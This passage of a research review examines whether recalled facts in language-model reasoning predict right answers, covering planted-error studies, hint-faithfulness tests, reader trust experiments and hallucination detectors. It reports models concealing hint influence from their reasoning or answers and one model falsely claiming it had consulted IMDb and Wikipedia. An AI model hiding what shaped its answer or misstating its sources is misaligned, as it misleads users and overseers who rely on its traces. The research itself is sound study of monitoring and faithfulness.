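So far, a single false fact has been enough to trigger the warning, but a checker could instead use recall accuracy, the share of recalled facts that are true. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar score for 13 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Four strong models listed the knowledge that each question requires, and a program reduced the lists to about 112,000 short statements. A smaller model then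 checked the knowledge in each model's reasoning against the statements for that question.

| Model | Average share of correct knowledge before right answers | Average share before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.5% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98.2% | 60.9% |

All 13 models recalled facts less accurately before wrong answers than before correct ones, but most of what they recalled before wrong answers was still correct. Someone who spot-checked two or three statements from one of those traces could easily find no errors.

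These averages don't show how many wrong answers a warning would catch. If every trace before a wrong answer had one false statement in eight, the average would be about 88%, and a warning triggered by any false statement would catch all the wrong answers. The average would be the same if 12% of those traces were entirely false and the rest entirely true, but the warning would then catch only 12% of the wrong answers. The reference list may also exaggerate the difference in recall accuracy between right and wrong answers. The four models wrote it by listing knowledge that leads to the correct option, so a true statement that points to another option may have nothing to match.

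Hwang and colleagues also measured how much of the listed knowledge each trace included. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share was 92.8% before right answers and 85.7% before wrong ones. For the weakest model in the table, it was 75.8% and 49.1%. When the researchers gave Llama-3-8B the knowledge it had misapplied or left out, it correctly answered 66.2% of a group of previously failed questions. A missing fact can therefore contribute to a wrong answer, but a checker can't detect the omission by looking for false statements.

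Recall accuracy can also predict which model is better without predicting which answers are wrong. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* reports a correlation of 0.998 between average accuracy on medical benchmarks and the average Knowledge Index, its score for the share of reasoning steps consistent with textbooks. The correlation is across differently trained versions of two 7-billion-weight models, so it shows that versions with better knowledge got more questions right overall. But on one benchmark, PubMedQA, reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy from 71.2% to 78.4% while its Knowledge Index fell from 59.7% to 55.0%.

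### Remembering past events and predicting others

How accurately a model recalls one event might also indicate how well it will judge a similar one. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested this in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, using yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They collected 1,300 questions that had closed in 2023 and 2024, and 1,350 open questions due to close from September 2026 onwards. The topics ranged from elections to the weather. They asked four models each question once: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

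For the closed questions, the prompt asked the model for a probability for each outcome and whether it truly remembered the event. If it did, it had to give the outcome and at least two details that would confirm the memory, such as a date, a score or a venue. If it didn't, the prompt told it not to invent any. The required format put these details after the probabilities, so they are not quite recall steps in this report's sense.

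The researchers gave each response one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Null | The model did not recall an outcome |
| 0 | It recalled the wrong outcome |
| 0.5 | It recalled the right outcome, but its reasoning or details contained a clear error |
| 1 | It recalled the right outcome, and the grader found no clear error |

A program compared the recalled outcome with the real one. Claude Haiku 4.5 used web search to check the reasoning and details only when the two matched, so the study can't show whether false details predict a wrong outcome.

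The grader was also lenient. Its instructions were to flag an error only when highly confident and to ignore dates that were off by days. In the paper's opening example, a model correctly recalls Anna Sawai's Emmy win but dates the ceremony to September 22 instead of September 15. That date would not count as an error under these rules.

Prediction error here is the squared difference between the model's probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model that gives a probability of 80% to an event that doesn't happen has an error of 0.64, and one that always answers 50% has an error of 0.25. The four models averaged about 0.10 on the closed questions.

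For each question, Bhaskara and colleagues found the ten closed questions with the most similar wording, leaving out any about the same event, and averaged the model's recall scores on them. They then compared different models on the same question, so that the question's difficulty could not explain the result. On the closed questions, squared error fell by 0.065 as the average recall score rose from 0 to 1. The link disappeared when they replaced the similar questions with ones that were random, very different or on other topics.

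These predictions, which the paper calls forecasts, were about events that had already happened, mostly before the models' training data ended, so a model could have done well by remembering the result. The open questions are a fairer test of forecasting, but they had no results yet, so the researchers measured how far each model's probability was from the betting price. When a model recalled similar events better, the squared difference between its probability and the price was smaller by 0.028. That shows closer agreement with the market, which can be wrong. The researchers found no statistically significant link when they used log loss, another measure of disagreement, or when they compared questions within a topic instead of models on the same question.

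Wrong recalled outcomes predicted a larger error than missing ones. Compared with a baseline of ten similar questions labelled 0.5, the model's squared error was about 0.04 higher when two of the ten had a wrong recalled outcome, and about 0.013 higher when the model recalled no outcome for those two. A model may therefore deserve more trust on related questions when it says it doesn't remember than when it confidently recalls something wrong.

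When models recalled the right outcomes of similar events, clear factual errors in the other details made no detectable difference to how well they did. The grader was lenient and gave some flawed memories full marks, which may have hidden a small effect. In this study, the useful warning was a wrongly recalled outcome, which a user can recognise only for events whose results are already known.

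## When recall and answer come apart

A model can recall true facts and still answer incorrectly, or reach the correct answer after recalling false ones. Both have ordinary causes, and a checker who knows those causes can often work out which false facts matter.

### True facts before a wrong answer

Some recalled facts are true but irrelevant. Suppose a model is asked who was Britain's prime minister in 1889, and it recalls that William Gladstone held the office four times and that a type of bag is named after him. Neither fact is about 1889, but the model may be more likely to answer "Gladstone" because it has just written about him.

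Irrelevant material measurably lowers a model's accuracy. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* reports a test in which a large model added irrelevant details to maths problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 89.69% of one set of school-level problems before the additions and 75.13% afterwards. On two harder sets, its accuracy fell by 6.8 and 8.4 percentage points. Some of the drop could come from additions that accidentally changed the right answer. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a similar weakness. Models were good at recognising an irrelevant thought when asked to judge it, but did badly when researchers planted the same thought in their own reasoning. In 28 of the 30 failures that the researchers read, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought.

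A list of true facts can also lack the one needed to answer the question. *Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about what people call rain, sleet or snow with a high concentration of acids. A search system supplied a passage about ice pellets. The passage was correct about how Americans and Britons use "sleet" differently, but it never mentioned acid, and the model answered "icy rain" instead of "acid rain". A passage that a model recalls can have the same gap. A checker can look for such gaps by asking whether the facts, if all true, would be enough to reach the answer.

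Finally, the model can correctly recall the facts it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. One problem in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 220, which are the smaller whole numbers that divide it exactly. Qwen3-4B-Base listed all 11 correctly but gave their sum as 304 instead of 284, an error that a reader can catch by adding the listed numbers.

### False facts before a right answer

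Errors in side details are the most harmless. One of Chen and colleagues' example questions is who wrote the song "The Glory of Love". LLaMA, a Meta model, wrote a passage that correctly named Billy Hill as the writer but described Benny Goodman, a clarinettist and bandleader, as a singer. It answered "Billy Hill". FLAN-T5, a Google model, wrote that Irving Berlin composed the song and answered "Irving Berlin". Both passages contain an error, but only FLAN-T5's is about who wrote the song.

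A model may also take back a false claim, for example by writing that Gladstone replaced Salisbury in 1888 and then correcting the year to 1892. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted how often this happened when a model answered questions about internet standards. In traces that led to right answers, the model went on to use 74% of its false claims and corrected or rejected the other 26%. These percentages match 14 and 5 out of 19, so the sample may have been very small. If they are typical, most false claims that come before right answers stay in the trace uncorrected and make no difference to the answer.

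Retracting false claims doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In one group of traces that ended in hallucinated answers, the model corrected or rejected 54% of its false claims. But it made 6.73 false claims per trace, compared with 0.73 in traces that ended in right answers, so many still stood.

The model may also reach the answer without using the false statement. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, show this with a word problem about a 10-acre vineyard. Each acre yields 5 tons of grapes, and each ton makes 2 barrels of wine. They changed the 5 to a 7 partway through GPT-4's reasoning, but GPT-4 still multiplied 10 by 5 and correctly answered 100 barrels. It could read the right number in the question. A closed-book question doesn't contain the fact, but the model may have stored the answer separately from the fact it got wrong.

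A model sometimes gets the right answer by luck. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* examined 30 cases in which a model answered correctly despite a planted irrelevant thought. The model identified the problem in 16 cases and worked out the answer again in its final response in 9. In the other 5, it seems to have guessed correctly, which is easy on a multiple-choice question. A false statement can also lead a model to the right answer. Liu and colleagues asked T5 to complete "an easel can have ___ or four legs". The statement "A tripod is a kind of easel", which is not true of a camera tripod, was just enough to change its answer from "two" to "three".

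### Two findings that seem to conflict

Chen and colleagues compared passages that models wrote from memory with passages that DPR, a trained search system, retrieved from Wikipedia. They used 500 questions from Natural Questions and scored the passages with CONNER, a set of automatic measures. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but the comparison still shows which kinds of mistake matter.

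| Source of the passage | Factual | Relevance score, from 0 to 1 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (retrieved) | 97.78% | 0.75 | 36.86% |
| LLaMA | 94.20% | 0.73 | 42.00% |
| ChatGPT | 83.63% | 0.85 | 43.35% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.40% | 0.68 | 32.47% |

ChatGPT's passages were 14 points less factual than the retrieved ones but led to more right answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes.

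Liu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Judging by their figures, whether a statement is true seems to decide whether it helps or misleads the model. Two raters judged short statements that had changed a model's answer. Of the statements that corrected the answer and that the raters considered helpful, 95% were factual, while 86% of those that misled the model and that the raters considered harmful were not.

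Part of the conflict comes from how each group measured its results. CONNER's factual score excludes claims that the program couldn't verify as well as claims that the evidence contradicted. For ChatGPT, 13.6% of claims were unverified and only 2.77% were contradicted. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may therefore be true claims that the program couldn't confirm. The retrieved passages had an advantage because they came from Wikipedia, as did most of the evidence. But FLAN-T5, with 13.8% of its claims contradicted, did worse than the search system, so generated passages can be too inaccurate to help.

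The 86% figure has problems too. Statements that contradicted the right answer counted as harmful, and such statements are nearly always false. The figure also describes only about a dozen statements. At most 100 were rated, the published shares imply that about 29% of those misled the model, and the raters considered 39% of the misleading ones harmful.

The raters judged 21% of the misleading statements helpful and about 40% neither helpful nor harmful. So in most cases where a statement led the model to a wrong answer, the raters did not think the statement pointed to one. Someone relying on fact-checking might have found nothing wrong with these statements.

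The position of the errors explains most of the remaining conflict. Liu and colleagues looked at statements of a sentence or two, chosen because they had changed the answer, so an error in one is likely to be in the part that matters. The passages in the CONNER study were longer and full of details that nobody had asked about, such as who had recorded a song and when, so many of their errors could not harm the answer.

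Relevance partly explains why the search system, DPR, did badly even though its passages were accurate, because a true passage about ice pellets can't supply the term "acid rain". But LLaMA's passages scored slightly lower on relevance than DPR's and still led to more right answers. The score measures how well a passage matches the question, and a passage about sleet can match a question about sleet without containing the answer.

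Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly a passage's relevance and factuality were associated with right answers, using Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1. For retrieved passages, the association was 0.19 for relevance and 0.04 for factuality. For generated passages, it was −0.02 for relevance and 0.15 for factuality. A likely reason is that a property can predict right answers only if it varies. Nearly all the retrieved passages were true, so they differed mainly in relevance. The generated passages were usually on topic, so they differed more in factuality. A recall step is generated text, so factuality is a better guide than relevance when checking one, although 0.15 is a weak association.

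A checker can do better by testing whether the answer depends on the false fact, which means replacing that fact with the true one and seeing whether the same answer follows. Correcting the recall to say that Benny Goodman was a clarinettist doesn't change the answer that Billy Hill wrote the song. Correcting the Eiffel Tower's opening from 1887 to 1889 still leaves Salisbury as prime minister. But if Gladstone's return is corrected from 1888 to 1892, "Gladstone" is no longer the answer. Recall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every claim the same weight.

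### Errors about facts the model knows

A false recalled fact suggests that the model doesn't know the true one, but it may. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, published in July 2026, tested this with 2,500 maths problems and two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The procedure had four steps:

1. The small model solved a problem, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, checked the answer.
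2. If the answer was wrong, the larger model found the earliest sentence that had sent the solution off course.
3. It decided whether that sentence contradicted something earlier in the text or was a factual error.
4. It rewrote each factual error as a separate question, which the small model then answered without seeing the original problem.

The researchers called the original mistake a *context-sensitive factual hallucination* if the small model got the separate question right, and a knowledge gap if it got the question wrong again.

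Context-sensitive errors made up nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the full results were:

| Outcome | Share of all problems |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 66.32% |
| Context-sensitive factual error | 22.76% |
| Contradiction of earlier text | 7.12% |
| Knowledge gap | 3.80% |

The model could answer the separate question in 86% of the cases that involved a factual error (22.76 out of 26.56). When GPT-OSS-120B did the classifying, context-sensitive errors made up 59% of the wrong answers instead of 68%, but were still the largest group.

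These "facts" are mostly steps in a calculation. One sample question in the instructions to the larger model asks for a² + b² when a + b = 5 and ab = 6. Answering 11 instead of 13 is a slip rather than a failure to remember a fact, so the 70% may not hold for recalled facts such as birthdays or the names of prime ministers. The procedure also can't separate the influence of the surrounding text from chance. A model that gets a step right nine times out of ten will sometimes get it wrong in a long solution and right when asked again, even if the context had no effect. To isolate the effect of context, researchers would have to repeat the step many times in both settings. The test with irrelevant details is better evidence that context matters, because it compares accuracy over whole sets of problems.

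The remedy in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* relies on the fact that slips tend to vary between attempts. During training, the model solves each problem eight times and checks whether each step of a solution is supported by the other seven solutions, contradicted by them or neither. Agreement with a solution that reached the right answer counts four times as much as agreement with one that did not. Training gives more credit to the steps with the most support. Afterwards, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 72.24% of the problems, and context-sensitive errors fell from 22.76% to 16.90%. The baseline is the model before this training, so some of the improvement probably comes from reinforcement learning in general. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the method beat standard training of the same kind by 1.7 points.

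Users can apply the same idea without any training by asking about a doubtful recalled fact in a new conversation. If the new reply contradicts the recalled fact, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that the fact is correct, because a model that has learned a false date will repeat it every time.

### Planting an error and watching the answer

Changing what a trace states and seeing whether the answer changes partly tests whether the trace is faithful. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the corruptions included confidently asserting a wrong option, ruling out the right one and negating a factual claim.

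Google's Gemma-2-9B still answered about 78% of the MMLU items correctly, compared with about 37% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that reaches the right answer from a corrupted step can't have relied on that step alone. Difficulty made a large difference, and the share of Gemma's answers that the planted error turned wrong ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts", a subject that consists largely of world statistics and is one of the closest to plain recall. Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps have more influence when the question is near the limit of what the model can do.

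If this holds for recalled facts, a false fact will often appear alongside a correct answer on easy questions and often cause the wrong answer on hard ones. Gekhman and colleagues' audit doesn't clearly show this pattern, since the link between false facts and wrong answers to the same question was about equally weak on their easier and harder benchmarks. But they didn't plant the errors, so the two results are hard to compare.

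It is less certain whether the models silently ignored the planted errors or pointed them out and corrected them. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations that reached a right answer, using four versions of the sorting instructions. It labelled 4.0% of these continuations as silent with one version and 89.2% with another.

People did the sorting for Yee and colleagues, who added 1 or 101 to a number in the reasoning of three models from 2023 and 2024. They counted a correction as visible if the model commented on the error, redid the calculation or stated the right value straight afterwards. These are their results for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, as shares of all responses:

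| Model | Amount added | Right answer | Right, with a visible correction | Right, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

GPT-4 usually showed its correction, while Claude 3 Opus almost never did. All three models recovered more often from the larger error, which is easier to notice. Yee and colleagues call a visible correction "faithful" in the sense that the text supports the conclusion, but the model may not have used the text to reach it.

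GPT-4 recovered from planted errors much less often when they were repeated. When the planted number conflicted with one already in the text, GPT-4 recovered on 95% of the GSM8K problems. When the planted number was the result of a new calculation, it recovered on 79%, and when the same false result appeared twice, on only 26%. Closed-book questions rarely contain a correct copy of the fact that the model needs, so a false recalled fact is more like a wrong result than a miscopied number. The model may be especially unlikely to correct a false date that it has already repeated.

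Planted errors can also make models look better at recovering than they are. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In one case the reasoning ended with $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the discrepancy. Such silent recovery happened in 55–78% of cases on GSM8K. It also happened when the researchers wrote new problems that the models could not have memorised, and when they hid the question so that the models had only the corrupted reasoning.

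Right answers after wrong reasoning almost disappeared when no error was planted, making up at most 1.9% of the samples on GSM8K. When the models' own reasoning ended in a wrong result, they gave the right answer only 7–11% of the time. Phan and colleagues take the planted-error results as evidence of a hidden ability to detect mistakes, but that ability seems to help little with the models' own mistakes. This is probably because the planted mistakes were in problems that the models could usually solve, whereas their own mistakes occur where they are weak. The lower figures are the better guide to what happens after a model recalls a false fact, because that is also the model's own mistake.

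There is less evidence about factual questions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) analysed 240 responses in which two open reasoning models supported a false claim that the user's question took for granted. In 82% of them, the model made minor errors while gathering evidence and carried them through to a confident conclusion. The researchers suggest that models backtrack less on facts than in mathematics because nothing in the text shows that a fact is wrong. For example, a wrong year looks as plausible as the right one. Because the study analysed only failures, the 82% figure doesn't show how often models recover from such errors.

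Correcting a false fact in the trace often fails to correct the answer. Lu and colleagues edited traces that had led to hallucinated answers and let the model continue from the edit. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but the hallucination was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. The model often went on to produce new false claims. Edits near the start of a trace had more effect than later ones.

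### Influences that the trace leaves out

A trace can also be unfaithful because it leaves out something that influenced the answer. The filler-text experiment showed that calculation that isn't visible in the text can change an answer. Researchers have studied omissions more directly by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and comparing the answers with and without it. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint can shift a model's answers even if its reasoning never mentions the hint. The paper restarts the model from different points in its reasoning to find out whether the hint acts at one step or as a slight bias that builds up along the way.

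*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models chose the wrong option that a hint had suggested. In 11.8% of them, the model did not acknowledge the hint in either its reasoning or its answer. In some of these cases, the model might have chosen that option without the hint, and so had nothing to acknowledge. The figures also depend on the method used to judge the reasoning. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful about hints, while another rated 82.6% as faithful.

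Both studies found that models leave out more in the answer than in the reasoning. According to Young, someone who reads only the answers misses more than half of the cases in which a hint had an influence. In an extreme example from *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers, by a rough keyword count. This matters for users who can't see the reasoning and instead ask the model to list the relevant facts in its reply. By the time a reasoning model writes that list, it may have settled on an answer for reasons it won't include.

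### Checking a recall step that isn't faithful

Recalled facts can still be worth checking when they may have had nothing to do with the answer, because a claim can be false whatever part it played. For answers based on supplied documents, *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) separates whether a step agrees with the document from whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. A step can do either without doing the other.

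Suppose a user mentions that a teacher thinks Gladstone was prime minister when the Eiffel Tower opened. The model adopts the suggestion, then writes that Gladstone replaced Salisbury in 1888 and answers "Gladstone". The recalled facts are unfaithful because the teacher's opinion caused the answer. Someone who looks up the date will still find that it is wrong and that the correct date rules Gladstone out. A model that invents support for a wrong answer may be easier to catch than one that gives no reasons, since the true facts often support a different answer.

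The model could have followed the teacher's suggestion and still listed only true facts about Gladstone, in which case the check would have found nothing. A false claim among the recalled facts also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported or invalid step still reached the right answer. They chose traces that automatic judges disagreed about, so the share may be different in ordinary use.

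Unfaithfulness is a bigger problem for someone who wants to repair the answer. If the false date didn't produce "Gladstone", correcting the date may not change the answer. Most of Lu and colleagues' edits failed to reverse the hallucination. When a user finds a false fact that bears on the answer, looking up the answer is therefore much more reliable than telling the model about the mistake and accepting its next reply.

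## How a visible recall step affects readers and automatic detectors

Readers can expose a wrong answer by looking up the recalled facts, but many never do. They find the facts plausible and accept the answer, so a recall step can make a wrong answer look better supported to them than it would alone. A recall step can also mislead the many automatic detectors that judge an answer by how certain the model seems, because a model may become more certain after writing facts that point to its answer.

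### Readers and highlighted facts

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model repeats the question with tags around its key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags around the phrases that use those facts. The reader sees the tags as coloured highlights and can trace a number in the answer back to the question. The tagged facts come from the question rather than the model's memory, so a reader can check them without consulting another source.

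The researchers recruited 63 students, who each judged whether 10 answers were right or wrong, with at most two minutes per answer. The questions covered maths word problems and reading comprehension, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, while the others saw the same text without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
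| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, students worked faster but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without. The 5.7-point gain on right answers could easily be chance, because scores varied widely between students and each group had only about 30, but the 17.4-point loss on wrong answers is much harder to attribute to chance.

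Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve readers' overall accuracy in ordinary use, because models are usually right. By their figures, this happens only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, a larger share of the answers readers accept would be wrong than without highlights. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that share would be about 5.6% with highlights and 3.8% without.

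### Readers who cannot work out the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had to rely on the explanation. They showed high-school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

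| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. With the full trace, people accepted more of the right answers but just as many of the wrong ones, so it didn't help them catch errors. Arguments for and against the answer seemed to help, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could be chance.

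People were also poor judges of which traces had helped them. When they rated a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

These problems need calculation more than memory. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to closed-book answering, in which 308 people answered difficult objective questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta's answers came with supporting details, links to sources, both or neither. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

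People also relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted each other. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not put the contradictions there deliberately, so those questions may have differed in other ways. But the finding suggests that a list of facts helps readers most when an error is visible in the list itself. A reader would be suspicious of a list that dates Gladstone's return to both 1888 and 1892, but not of one that gives only 1888.

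Missing facts are harder for readers to notice than other errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers introduced different kinds of errors into chains of reasoning, and readers were worst at detecting omitted steps. Readers' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's output, even when the reasoning was flawed.

### How uncertainty becomes a hallucination score

A detector without access to outside evidence has to rely on signs that the model is unsure. The simplest sign is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

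perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean it was less certain. In an invented example, a model gives the wrong answer "William Gladstone", which consists of two tokens. When it answers directly, it gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, so the perplexity is 1.67. If it first writes that Gladstone replaced Salisbury in 1888, the probabilities might rise to 0.95 and 0.99. The perplexity would then fall to 1.03, making the same wrong answer look almost certain.

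Other detectors sample many answers to the same question. If a model answers "Gladstone", "Salisbury" and "Disraeli" in different attempts, its answers are probably guesses. SelfCheckGPT compares the original answer with 20 new samples. One version uses a separate program to look for contradictions, and another prompts a language model to check whether the samples support each sentence of the original answer. EigenScore converts 15 samples into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how spread out the lists are.

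A third group of detectors uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. These detectors compute a score from a pattern in the activations, for example how strongly they favor one next token. Finally, a program can ask the model how confident it is.

Researchers often compare detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

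### Fewer errors, weaker warnings

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, measured how step-by-step reasoning affects eight of these detectors. Four open models (Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Mistral-7B, and a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek R1's output) answered questions from TriviaQA, PopQA, HaluEval and TruthfulQA, and summarised news articles. The researchers compared direct answers with answers to three prompts that ask for reasoning, the simplest of which was "Think about it step by step."

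That prompt usually reduced errors. Llama-8B's accuracy, measured by exact text matching, rose from 30.3% to 35.1% on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and from 79.4% to 81.6% on TriviaQA. But the DeepSeek model's truthfulness score fell from 56% to 21% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

The table gives the AUROC of six detectors for Llama-8B, before and after the researchers added the prompt.

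| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.754 → 0.729 | 0.756 → 0.699 |
| EigenScore | 0.708 → 0.730 | 0.704 → 0.676 |
| SelfCheckGPT, looking for contradictions | 0.629 → 0.694 | 0.822 → 0.779 |
| SelfCheckGPT, asking a model | 0.653 → 0.544 | 0.772 → 0.693 |
| Internal activations (hidden score) | 0.665 → 0.634 | 0.594 → 0.572 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.768 → 0.651 | 0.644 → 0.594 |

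Performance fell most for detectors that ask a model for its opinion of an answer. For example, a model incorrectly answered a question about Walter Matthau's first film. When prompted to break the question into parts, it added a claim that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, which it had not consulted, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still gave some sign of the error, because the correct answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples for EigenScore and 1 of 20 for SelfCheckGPT.

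Across models, datasets and prompts, AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%). This is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since about half would fall by chance if reasoning made no difference. In a breakdown for seven of the detectors, AUROC fell in 66% of comparisons when the researchers graded answers by matching text, but in only 53% when they graded by meaning. EigenScore got worse in exactly half of its comparisons.

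A fall in AUROC can also have a harmless cause. If reasoning corrects the answers the model was unsure about, the remaining mistakes will mostly be confident ones, which are harder to detect. In a pilot experiment on multiple-choice science questions, step-by-step prompting reduced Llama-8B's error rate from 9.5% to 2.3%, while the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.860 to 0.774. A user is better off with the reasoning, because without it a detector would have to catch three-quarters of the original errors to do as well. On PopQA, reasoning removed only about one error in 15, so weaker detection could easily outweigh the gain.

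### Neurons that predict a hallucination

The warning may move to a different part of the model instead of disappearing. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked for it in individual neurons, the small units of calculation inside a model. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the strength of its outgoing connections, then trained a classifier, a simple statistical program, to predict wrong answers from a small set of these scores. They did this for five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using 1,000 questions from each of six fields: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code.

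When the model answered directly, the classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on new questions from the field they were trained on, but only 0.563 on other fields. One classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually rated right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

With step-by-step prompting, the average AUROC within a field rose slightly, to 0.806. In 6 of the 30 combinations of model and field, the model gave the same answers with or without the prompt, so detection did not change. Detection improved in 18 of the other 24 and got worse in 6. On general-knowledge questions, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.995 for Mistral-7B but fell from 0.805 to 0.698 for Llama-8B.

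This partly conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' results, but Vaddi and Vaddi trained a new classifier for each kind of prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues used detectors that need no training. A retrained classifier can learn whatever signs of error remain after reasoning. Vaddi and Vaddi's result doesn't show that a classifier trained on direct answers would still work once the model starts listing facts.

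Vaddi and Vaddi also found that the classifiers used different neurons after step-by-step prompting, and concluded that reasoning reorganises the signal. But some of that change would have happened without the prompting. When they retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random starting point, the two sets of neurons overlapped by an average of only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The model as its own checker

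A recall step can also help a model judge a statement that it or someone else has already written. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, started with 26,803 sentences stating known facts. A model paraphrased each one, then made a false version by changing a key word. In a sentence about Paul Mounsey, for example, it changed "a musician from Scotland" to "a musician from Ireland". The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, either immediately or after a prompt to think step by step. In the second case, it split the sentence into parts and recalled what it knew about each, including that Mounsey is Scottish.

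| Model | False sentences caught, direct judgement | False sentences caught after recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% |

The recall step made GPT-3.5 Turbo much better at catching false sentences, but its false alarm rate also rose, from about 4% to 11%. It caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It generally did better on popular subjects.

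Kadotani and colleagues call the false sentences the model's "own hallucinations", but the model wrote them on request. To test whether it would have made the same mistakes without being asked to, they hid the changed word and had the model fill the gap. It produced the same false word 3.17% of the time, which is more than the 0.78% expected by chance but still means that most of the sentences were not mistakes the model was likely to make. A model that called Mounsey Irish without being asked for a false sentence would probably also recall that he is Irish when it checked the sentence.

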